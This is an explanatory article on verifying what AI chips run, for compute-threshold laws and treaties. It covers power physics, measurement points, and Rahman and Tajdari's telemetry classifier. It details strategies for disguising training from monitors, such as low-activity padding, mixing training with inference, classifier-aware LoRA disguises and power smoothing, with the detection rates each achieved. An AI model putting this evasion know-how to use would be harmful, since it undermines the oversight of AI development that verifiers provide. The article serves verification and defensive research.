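# Verifying what AI chips are running: power and performance side channels, reference workloads and their limits

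## What a verifier needs to know about a chip

Verification of AI chip use means checking from outside what work the processors in a data centre are doing. Interest in it comes from several laws, and many proposed international agreements, that apply to an AI model according to how much computation went into making it. The company that trains the model can count this computation, but an outside party that does not trust the company's count needs other evidence. The hardware provides some, because the power a chip draws, the heat it gives off and the time it takes all vary with the job.

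The chips a verifier would check are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed them to draw images, but they also suit AI because they do thousands of multiplications and additions at once.

### Why rules count computation

Training a leading AI model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips are costly physical objects that few firms can make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. They were more guarded about using the size of a training run to judge the danger that the finished model poses, which is what a government cares about. They wrote that size is "sometimes a proxy" for that danger.

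A training threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer that passes it takes on legal duties, such as reporting to a government, or, under stricter proposals, breaks the agreement. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as an addition or multiplication.

The standard historical example is US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they were protected, and report the results of safety tests. Anyone with a cluster in a single data centre also had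 to report its location and total computing power if the cluster had fast enough networking and was capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, after fifteen months. Order 14409 of June 2026 instead sorts models by their performance on classified tests of cyber capability and asks developers to submit to a voluntary review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other laws still use a compute threshold. California's law on frontier models sets it at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York has adopted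 the same figure. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 by June 2025, and adds that far fewer are above 10^26.

There is disagreement over where to set the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, argued that regulators should also look at what models can do, and repeated the company's recommendation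 of a 10^25 threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected days earlier that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Lower training compute makes verification harder wherever the threshold is set. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that agreements built on monitoring large clusters lose their effectiveness if small, unmonitored ones are enough to train dangerous models. Even at a monitored site, a threshold ten times lower means the verifier can tolerate only a tenth as much hidden work.

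### An early proposal to monitor the chips

Under each of these laws, the developer does the counting. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early and detailed proposal for checking the count. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The scheme is meant for governments enforcing rules at home and for countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty. It has three parts. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory so that an inspector can retrieve it later. The developer keeps enough records of every training run to prove how the weights in the snapshot were produced. Governments follow chips through the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large untracked stock.

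The design requires firmware that the chip's owner cannot alter and inspectors who have access to the chips. Shavit accepted these requirements partly because training was hard to distinguish from other chip workloads. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart also thought that classifying a chip's activity from measures such as power consumption was "likely difficult" against a state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Most of the experiments testing whether such classification works date from 2026.

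### What a chip does in training and in serving

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs. It proceeds in steps, each of which processes a new batch of examples in three phases. In the *forward pass*, the chips run the batch through the model and measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones. In the *backward pass*, they work back through the model's layers and calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. In the *optimizer update*, they use these results to change the weights.

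The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the forward pass needs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, a ratio on which Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, rest part of their case that training is hard to disguise. The update adds little arithmetic. For a model with N weights that trains on D tokens, the total is therefore

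C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND.

A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 42 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26 operations. (The formula assumes that every weight takes part in processing every token. In many current models only a fraction do, and N then stands for that fraction.)

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both this parameter-based way of estimating training compute and a hardware-based one, which works from the chips. If a modern data-centre GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in real use, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or a little over three months on 30,000 such chips. An outsider who is not allowed to see the model or its data can use only the hardware-based estimate.

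Inference, the use of a trained model, consists only of forward passes, with no backward pass or optimizer update. Serving a language model to users has two phases. In *prefill*, the chip reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the weights from memory again, so memory speed usually limits how fast the chip can generate tokens. Prefill therefore resembles the forward pass of training much more closely than decode does.

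### Three questions about a chip

The *operator* is the company or state that controls the chips and their software. The *verifier* is the outside party that checks the operator's compliance. A *workload* is a job that a chip runs, such as training a model, serving one, or simulating the weather. The operator's *declaration* is its statement of which workloads its chips run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches a possible declaration, a table that lists every workload with its type, user, kind of chip, GPU-hours, model and data. One sample entry is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours.

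An operator will rarely let a rival inspect its code, data or weights to confirm such a table. Verifiers are therefore interested in *side channels*, the physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something about it without access to its contents. The term comes from cryptography, where attackers have recovered secret keys from a device's power draw. A verifier has a more modest aim, and can take readings from on-chip telemetry, which the chip supplies through software, or from its own sensor outside the chip.

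With those readings a verifier can try to answer three separate questions:

- What kind of work ran: training, inference or something else?
- Was it the work that the operator declared?
- How much work ran?

Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 GPUs declares that it only serves one chatbot to customers, and the verifier finds only inference in the power draw, with no sign of a backward pass. The operator may still be breaking the agreement. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, chips spend much of their time generating those attempts, which is inference. The site could be producing training material for a new model whose weights are updated elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on enforcing a slowdown, discusses measures that would stop developers from secretly using more than 5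 per cent of their computation for reinforcement learning.

The verifier then compares each signal with recordings of the declared chatbot, and the signals match. This is good evidence about the main job on each chip, but a small extra job may still run alongside the chatbot and alter the signal too little to notice. On a site of this size, even a small share of the capacity is a lot of computation. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could hold the error in their accounting scheme to about 6 per cent under determined evasion. Six per cent of this site is 6,000 chips, which at the rate above would reach 10^25 operations in 48 days and 10^26 in about sixteen months. An error of that size might be tolerable under the higher threshold but too large under the lower one.

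A verifier also cannot infer what chips were running from the total amount of computation they did. Even if that total matches the declaration exactly, the operator may have overstated its customer traffic and used the difference for training.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues combine these answers in what they call compute accounting. The verifier confirms that the declared workloads are genuine, adds up the computation they need, and compares the sum with the total that the site's chips performed. Such accounting should support the conclusion, described by Scher and Thiergart, that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to allow a violation. This conclusion applies only to data centres that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues treat finding secret ones as a separate task, and they would combine side-channel readings with other layers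 of evidence.

### Who is hiding the work, and from whom

How far a verifier can rely on a reading depends on who controls the machine that produced it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two adversaries.

The milder one is a cloud customer who rents GPU time and disguises training as something else. This customer controls only its own programs. The cloud provider does the checking, and it controls the operating system, the hardware and the readings. Executive Order 14110 relied on providers in this way, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. A customer might split one run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Catching that requires each provider to recognise training on its own chips.

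The harder adversary is an operator that owns the chips and hides work from an outside inspector. It controls all the software and decides which job runs where and when. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply here only under two assumptions, which they state: the operator cannot switch off or alter the chip's counters, and it cannot feed invented readings to the monitor. Software alone cannot guarantee either, so the guarantee must come from the chip or something attached to it. If the operator is a government, as in the hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that Scher and Thiergart describe, it also has the engineers, money and time to attack that hardware.

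A backward pass uses energy whichever adversary runs it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that evasion strategies transfer reasonably well from one setting to the other, so experiments on rented GPUs are informative about states too. They are informative only about disguising the work, because they assume that the readings are not forged.

### Scoring a detector

The *detection rate* is the share of prohibited workloads that raise an alarm; many papers call it recall or sensitivity. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of permitted workloads that raise one. Neither means much without the other, because a detector that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100 per cent. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and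 a cloud provider that wants to keep its customers to set a higher one.

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the classifier is accurate. On ordinary workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. If a verifier applied it once to each of 10,000 chips, ten of which were secretly training, it would probably catch all ten but also flag about 306 chips that were not training, so only about one alarm in 32 would be genuine. In the paper, more than 97 per cent of alarms were correct, but training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs. Repeating the measurement is of limited help, because a permitted workload that resembles training once will probably do so again.

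*Held-out testing* means measuring these rates on data that played no part in building the detector. The value of the score depends on which data the researchers hold out. Holding out random runs tests the detector only on new recordings of workloads that were used to build it. Holding out every run from one GPU model tests whether it works on unfamiliar hardware, and holding out every run that uses one family of evasion strategies tests whether it catches an unfamiliar strategy. Rahman and Tajdari ran all three tests. The evasion test comes closest to the situation under an agreement, where the operator chooses its method after studying the detector. However, the same team built the classifier and devised all twenty evasion families in the study, and a state would devise its own.

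## How a computation shows in power draw

### From transistors to watts

A processor computes by switching transistors on and off. Every switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of wiring and circuitry, and this takes energy. The amount of charge that a circuit holds per volt is its capacitance. For a whole chip, the switching-power law adds up the effect:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

P is the chip's power in watts, or joules per second. C is the total capacitance of its logic, V is the supply voltage (about one volt on current AI chips), and f is the clock frequency in ticks per second. The activity factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the capacitance that switches in a given tick. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes CV² joules from the supply, so αCV² is the energy per tick, and multiplying by f gives the energy per second. The static power P_stat is what the chip draws whether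 or not it computes, for instance because current leaks through transistors that are switched off.

A verifier wants to count operations, not clock ticks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, rewrite the law accordingly. If the chip completes n operations per tick, its rate is F = nf operations per second. Replacing f with F/n gives

P = (αCV²/n)F + P_stat.

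The expression in brackets is the energy of one operation, r. Static power and everything else that is not computation, such as cooling and communication with other devices, make up the overhead P₀. All of these quantities can change from moment to moment, so

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t).

At a fixed voltage, the energy spent on arithmetic doesn't depend on the clock frequency. Doing the same work twice as fast doubles the power spent on arithmetic but halves the time.

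Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If each operation takes one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules), the arithmetic draws 312 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 312 watts, on top of the overhead. At the same energy per operation, the arithmetic in a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10¹⁴ joules, or about 28 gigawatt-hours. A verifier who knew the energy per operation (r) and the overhead power (P₀) could take the total energy from an electricity meter, subtract the overhead, divide by r and compare the result with a legal threshold. But if each operation took two picojoules instead of one, 28 gigawatt-hours would be enough for only 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

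The result would also count the operations the hardware executed, which can be more than the training run strictly needs. Baker and colleagues point out that developers often have chips recompute intermediate results during the backward pass, because fetching stored copies from memory can be slower. The power meter registers this repeated work, which the estimate C ≈ 6ND leaves out.

### Why the energy per operation varies

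The number format has the largest effect on r. AI chips can represent a number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, among other widths. Narrower numbers need smaller circuits, so the chip can complete more operations per clock tick. The A100's peak rate rises from 19.5 trillion operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The chip does not draw 32 times as much power when it uses 8-bit integers, so each 8-bit operation must take far less energy.

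The data matter too, because a circuit uses energy when a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back, and multiplying a long series of zeros flips very few bits. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), an A100 multiplying large matrices of 64-bit numbers drew 67 per cent more power with random values than with fixed ones, for the same number of operations. The paper's hypothesis is that the random values caused more bit flips. The chip has 3,456 multiply-add units for this format, each with 192 input bits that can flip on every clock cycle. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this and later evidence, including work by Gregersen and colleagues (2024), who varied the values in matrices and their arrangement and saw power change by almost 40 per cent. In their main tests on an A100, the average running time stayed the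 same to the microsecond, so timing the job would not have revealed the difference.

Fetching data also takes energy. According to figures that Kimpson and colleagues cite, one access to a GPU's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as an access to on-chip memory. Large matrix multiplications use little of this energy per operation, because the chip uses each number many times once it has fetched it. A job that uses each number only once or twice needs much more energy per operation.

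In the formula, the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Chips raise and lower the voltage together with the clock speed, to save power or to stay within a temperature limit. Kimpson and colleagues estimate, without having measured it, that the energy per operation varies by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5, across a voltage range of plus or minus 10 per cent.

Very different jobs can therefore draw the same power. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second at two picojoules each and a chip that does 200 trillion at one picojoule each both use 200 watts for arithmetic. The operator chooses the number format, the data and the clock speed, and an outside power meter cannot separate their effects. On the A100, the most energy-intensive operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, so an operator could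 hide a lot of work from a verifier who has only a meter. Baker and colleagues expect that measurements may yield only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was serving one. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those options.

### The phases of training and serving

The rise and fall of a chip's power draw over time is a better guide to what kind of work ran than total energy, which reveals little. Much of this variation depends on whether arithmetic or memory is holding up the computation. The 80-gigabyte version of the A100 can read about two trillion bytes per second from its main memory. At its peak rate, it does about 150 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte.

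The forward and backward passes of training multiply large matrices. They use each weight for every token in the batch, so they can keep the arithmetic units busy. The optimizer update handles each weight only once. It reads the weight, the correction the backward pass calculated for it and usually one or two running averages, does a few operations and writes the results back. The arithmetic units sit idle for most of this phase while data moves to and from memory, so the chip's activity dips until the next forward pass begins.

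Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this dip with a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They trained seventeen openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The forward and backward passes gave a fairly even signal, while the update was brief and quiet. Frequencies above 20 kHz held about 1.5 per cent of the signal's power during the update and less than half a per cent in the other phases, but the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. A sensor can therefore detect these differences while running far slower than the chip's clock, which completes more than a billion cycles a second.

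In serving, arithmetic speed limits prefill, as it does the forward pass. Decode for a single user performs two operations for each 16-bit weight it reads, or one per byte, while the chip could perform 150 per byte. Operators serve many users at once so that the users share each read of the weights, but memory bandwidth usually remains the limit, and decode draws less power than prefill. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) cites measurements on five model sizes in which decode power hardly changed with the GPU's clock frequency.

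Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only prefill-style forward passes, with no decode. This makes the comparison strict in one respect, because prefill is harder than decode to tell from training. However, the recordings do not show the power signal of an ordinary chatbot, with its mixture of prompts and long answers.

### The rhythm of many chips

Training repeats the same step, but on one chip this cycle has little effect on total power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that on a busy A100 drawing about 370 watts, the cycle changed the draw by only a few watts, or roughly 0.4 per cent. The deep dips on the H200 are consistent with this because the probe there responded only to changes in current faster than 34 Hz, so it measured the fast ripple and not the total. The A100 readings came from the chip's own slower power sensor,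 which may have blurred short events.

The large swings in power draw come from chips working in step. A big training run divides each batch among thousands of GPUs, and each calculates corrections to the weights from its own share. The GPUs must combine these corrections before any can start the next step, and those that finish early wait for the slowest. Their arithmetic units are mostly idle while they communicate, so power draw falls across all the GPUs together and rises again when they resume computing.

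*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia in which GPUs drew close to their rated maximum while computing and could fall close to idle power while communicating. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at 80 per cent for an Nvidia H100 and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might alternate between 35 and 7 megawatts. In the mathematical model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), the drop is only about 30 per cent, and computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. Software may explain some of the difference, because developers can shorten the idle time by overlapping part of the communication with arithmetic.

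When the power draw of many chips rises and falls in sync, the total swing grows in proportion to the number of chips. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. Across 10,000 chips, a synchronised swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, while independent fluctuations add up to about 100 times. Servers that answer users' requests mostly fluctuate independently, because the requests arrive and finish at different times. The synchronised swing of a large training run can therefore stand out in a whole building's power draw even though it is faint on a single chip.

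The power swings often repeat about once per second, but the rate varies with the job. In the trace that Choukse and colleagues analysed, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 Hz, within the busy phase of a slower cycle.

The best evidence that the rhythm can still be measured at the grid comes from the utility Dominion Energy. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analysed grid-side measurements of a 100-megawatt AI training load. The load's main rhythm was below 1 Hz, with bursts of activity at up to 7 Hz. For part of the record it had strong components at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz, which then abruptly vanished. The pattern can change completely every few days, because operators change how they schedule a job and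 divide it among chips. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that engineers at first mistook the 0.4 Hz cycle for a stability problem in the grid. Dominion knew that the site was used for training, so its data do not establish how reliably such a rhythm would identify training at a site whose purpose was in doubt.

### Where to measure

Electricity typically enters a data centre at thousands of volts and reaches the processor at about one volt. On the way it passes through transformers, backup supplies, distribution units, the racks that hold the servers, and voltage regulators next to the chip. Several of these stages store a little energy, which smooths out fast changes in power draw. A verifier can measure at any point along the path.

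| Place | Readings per second | What is visible | What is lost | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter on the chip | About 10 from reliable counters, up to 1,000 from less reliable ones | One chip's power, temperature, clock speed and data traffic | Events shorter than the counter's averaging window | The operator, whose software reports the values |
| Power cable of the GPU board | 10 million in the experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp | The phases of a training step on one chip | With their type of probe, steady current and therefore total energy | The verifier, if it owns the probe and can secure it inside the server |
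| Rack | Depends on the meter; built-in telemetry can take up to a second to register a change | The combined power of the rack's chips | Individual chips, and usually peaks of about 50 milliseconds | The operator for built-in telemetry, the verifier for its own meter |
| Facility feed | About 10 for a realistic meter, according to Kimpson and colleagues | The rhythm of large synchronised jobs | Individual chips, small jobs and the phases within a step | The verifier for the meter, the operator for all equipment behind it |
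| Grid connection | 30 or 60 | The whole site's power and changes in its rhythm over days | Fast fluctuations, and often the reason for a change | Usually the utility; the operator controls everything on its own site |

Even a counter on the chip averages over time. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of power measurement on an AMD GPU, used readings averaged over one millisecond. The error was about 20 per cent for a matrix multiplication that lasted longer than this window and about 80 per cent for a much shorter one. At the facility feed, the averaging window can determine whether the training rhythm is visible. A meter that averages over exactly one second cancels a 1 Hz rhythm, because every reading covers one complete cycle of high and low power. Such a meter would still be suitable for measuring total energy.

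Measuring power close to the chips makes it easier to estimate how much computation they did. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs account for only a little over half of the power budgeted for one recent Nvidia server. A verifier measuring at the facility feed must also subtract the power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, and each subtraction adds error. But Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings from every chip could require thousands of devices and changes to server design.

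Measurements far from the chips are also harder to interpret. Cheerla and Yogarathnam explain that a site that cuts its workload and a site that switches to its own backup supply can look identical from the grid. Operators also have legitimate reasons to smooth their demand, because large swings can damage generators. One US utility, Southern Company, limits a site's power fluctuations at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts. Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider prototype uses batteries and filters at the rack to spread a sudden 80 per cent drop in power over thirty seconds or more. If a data centre installs such equipment, the rhythm of training may largely disappear from the facility feed and the grid connection, and a verifier would have to measure between the batteries and the chips to see it.

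## Classifying work from the chip's own counters

The easiest readings for a verifier to collect are the ones a chip already takes of itself. Nvidia's GPUs report their power, temperature and activity through a software library called NVML, and a program can read them every second without noticeably slowing the job. These readings would suit the kind of agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the agreement would restrict training but not inference, graphics or physics simulations, so it works only if a verifier can tell training from the other workloads. In June 2026 Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari published a detailed test of whether the chip's own counters are enough to do this.

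### From nine counters to a label

Their software recorded nine numbers from each GPU every second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory the job occupied, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing in and out over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. The researchers divided these records into overlapping windows. In the main results, each window lasts 30 seconds and a new one starts every 15 seconds.

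They then reduced each window to 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as each counter's average and spread. Another 15 detect repetition by measuring how closely processor activity, power draw or memory use matches its own values from one to twenty seconds earlier. The remaining 34 include the share of time the chip sits idle, the ratio of power to activity and how quickly memory fills up at the start of a job. One reading a second is too slow to follow a training run whose steps take about a second each, because detecting a repeating pattern requires at least two readings per cycle. The classifier therefore has to rely largely on slower patterns.

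Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. A program builds each tree from a different random sample of labelled examples, then combines the trees' answers into a probability that the chip is training. The forest reached 98.2 per cent accuracy. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8 per cent on the same data, so combinations of features seem to matter more than any single feature.

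They also tested whether a single physical quantity, the ratio of operations to bytes fetched from memory, could distinguish training from permitted work. Training typically has a high ratio, so a verifier might flag any chip in the usual range for training. The researchers tested 286 configurations of permitted work on an H100, chosen because they were likely to be hard to classify, and 101 fell within that range. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic had almost exactly the same ratio as training.

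### How accurate the labels are

The data come from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from the laptop RTX 4050 to the data-centre B200. The runs lasted about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, and used about 117 GPU-hours because some ran on up to eight GPUs at once. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idling.

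The forest labelled 98.2 per cent of the 30-second windows correctly. The detection rate of 98.9 per cent and false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent in the earlier example come from the same test. Cutting the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline without an adversary, but the figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include nearly all the disguised ones. Their abstract also gives the 98.2 per cent figure for the whole corpus. They never split a run between the training data and the test data, but runs of the same workload could appear in both. The score therefore measures how well the classifier recognises familiar work, including familiar disguises. In a separate test on undisguised work only, they held out one whole workload at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6 per cent.

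The classifier works better on unfamiliar hardware when it is trained on more GPU models. A forest trained on one data-centre GPU was always more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but a forest trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, no better than chance. When the researchers held out each of nine models in turn and trained on the other eight, accuracy was 100 per cent for every held-out model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.4 and 99.8 per cent. A verifier could therefore train a classifier on a range of its own chips and use it at a site with a newer model, at least when nobody is disguising the work. These tests are weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar jobs, since many of the same workloads ran on several GPU models.

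At these rates, false alarms outnumber true ones even if secret training is ten times as common as in that example. If 10 of 1,000 GPUs are secretly training and the verifier classifies one window from each GPU, it can expect about 10 true alarms and 30 false ones. If those 10 GPUs used the disguise that worked best in the study, the verifier would catch about four of them and still have 30 false alarms to investigate.

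Continuous monitoring with a new window every 15 seconds requires 5,760 decisions per chip per day, and at the same false-alarm rate about 176 of those windows would be wrongly classified as training. If a few unusual workloads cause most of these errors, the verifier can examine each of those workloads once and allow for it afterwards. If the errors are scattered, almost every chip will raise a false alarm every day, and the verifier will have to ignore isolated alarms, which makes short bursts of training more likely to escape detection.

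The false-alarm rate in a real data centre could also be quite different, because Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference servers that handle many users at once. Commercial chatbots run on such servers, and this is probably the most common permitted workload a verifier would encounter.

### Disguised training

The researchers tested the classifier over five rounds, acting as both attacker and defender. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training as something else, measured how many got past the existing classifier, and then retrained it with the new examples. This produced twenty families of strategies. Once the classifier had been trained on a strategy, it detected that strategy every time. The harder test is to retrain it on everything except one strategy, then check whether it detects that one.

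| Round | Class of strategy | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining, with the tested strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining strategies | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
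| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the held-out test, the average detection rate over the eighteen families from the first four rounds was 95.2 per cent. Including the two families designed with knowledge of the classifier lowers the average to 92.2 per cent. Later papers have not always distinguished these figures from the accuracy on familiar work. Gargiulo and Kulp wrongly give 98.2 per cent as the held-out mean across all twenty families. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which studies a probe outside the chip, correctly gives 98 per cent as the general result and 43 per cent for the hardest unseen strategy.

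The average detection rate overstates how well the classifier would do against an operator, who would pick whichever strategy worked best. Five of the twenty families of strategies had a held-out detection rate below 90 per cent. One of them, from the first round, keeps the chip's activity low, and the classifier caught it only 59 per cent of the time. This strategy is expensive because a mostly idle chip trains slowly, so the operator needs more chips to finish the same run in the same time.

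Detection rates before retraining may be a better guide than the held-out test to how a verifier would perform against a new strategy. In the held-out test, the classifier has already learned from other strategies in the same round, some of them very similar to the one it faces. A real verifier would have no such examples until it had caught someone. When mixing training with inference was introduced in the third round, the existing classifier detected only about half of the mixed workloads. Detection before retraining was much better in the fourth round, which suggests that the classifier had learned something general by then, but the rate fell as low as 6 per cent in the fifth.

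In that fifth round, the researchers designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. They describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. Between rival states, such knowledge may be normal. *Part II* of a report on tamper-resistant monitoring hardware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that the whole system should be open source so that each side can check it for backdoors. A state that inspects the software monitoring its chips will also learn how to test disguises against it. The verifier could keep its sampling schedule secret, but probably not the classifier.

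Of the two fifth-round families, the retrained classifier caught 87 per cent of the one that updates all of a model's weights and 43 per cent of the one that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The 43 per cent figure is an average over only three variants. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the update is brief and easier to hide among inference. It also limits how much a model can change, which makes it better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one. The classifier's weakness on LoRA therefore matters most for rules that count later fine-tuning, such as California's.

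Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics ultimately favours the verifier, because the backward pass makes training take about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can spread that energy over time or do less training, but can't remove the difference. They conclude that diluting training with other work, or padding it with idle time, would cost too much at the scale of frontier models. But the argument depends on knowing how many tokens the chip processed, and the nine counters don't record tokens. A chip that trains on a million tokens may use as much energy as one that serves three million. The cost may also deter a company more than a government that has chips to spare.

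The strongest results are for training on several GPUs, the case that matters most for large models, where the lowest held-out detection rate was 99.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between GPUs that are training together. In data-centre servers, much of that traffic travels over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between its chips. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must detect it through its effects on other readings. The experiments used at most eight GPUs in a single server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights.

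The study tested only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI. An operator with skilled engineers could write its own low-level code to control the chip's activity more finely. The study also did not include chips from AMD, Huawei or Google, and an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover at least some of these.

### More detailed counters and fewer examples

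GPUs can also report far more detailed information through profiling software, which programmers use to speed up their code. It can count the operations and memory accesses in each small program, or kernel, that a chip runs. sept-usc's *Wave*, the published code for a paper at the 2026 computer-architecture conference ASPLOS, uses these counts to check the size of a language model. The amount of arithmetic in each matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions, so the counts limit what those dimensions can be. To test a claim that a model is at least or at most a certain size, the software searches for a model that fits the counts but contradicts the claim. Its tests use claims 25 per cent above and below the true size, and the chips include two consumer GPUs and the H100.

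This is more specific than detecting whether a chip is training. It could show, for example, that a cloud company is serving a smaller model than its customers paid for. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave's accuracy is 87 to 93 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with the random forest's, because Wave distinguishes between kinds of inference. But they also report that Wave's profiler adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier might accept that for an occasional spot check, but no operator could run a data centre that way.

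The method can also be extended to need fewer examples. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a one-class model, which learns what a single kind of work looks like and measures how far other work departs from it. The researchers fitted it only to power readings from training Llama models on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama recordings. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were much further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary of the learned class.

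The result suggests that language-model training has a common pattern across model families, which would help a verifier recognise training on a model it had never seen. The design is weaker than the random forest against an operator that disguises its training, because it treats anything unlike ordinary training as harmless.

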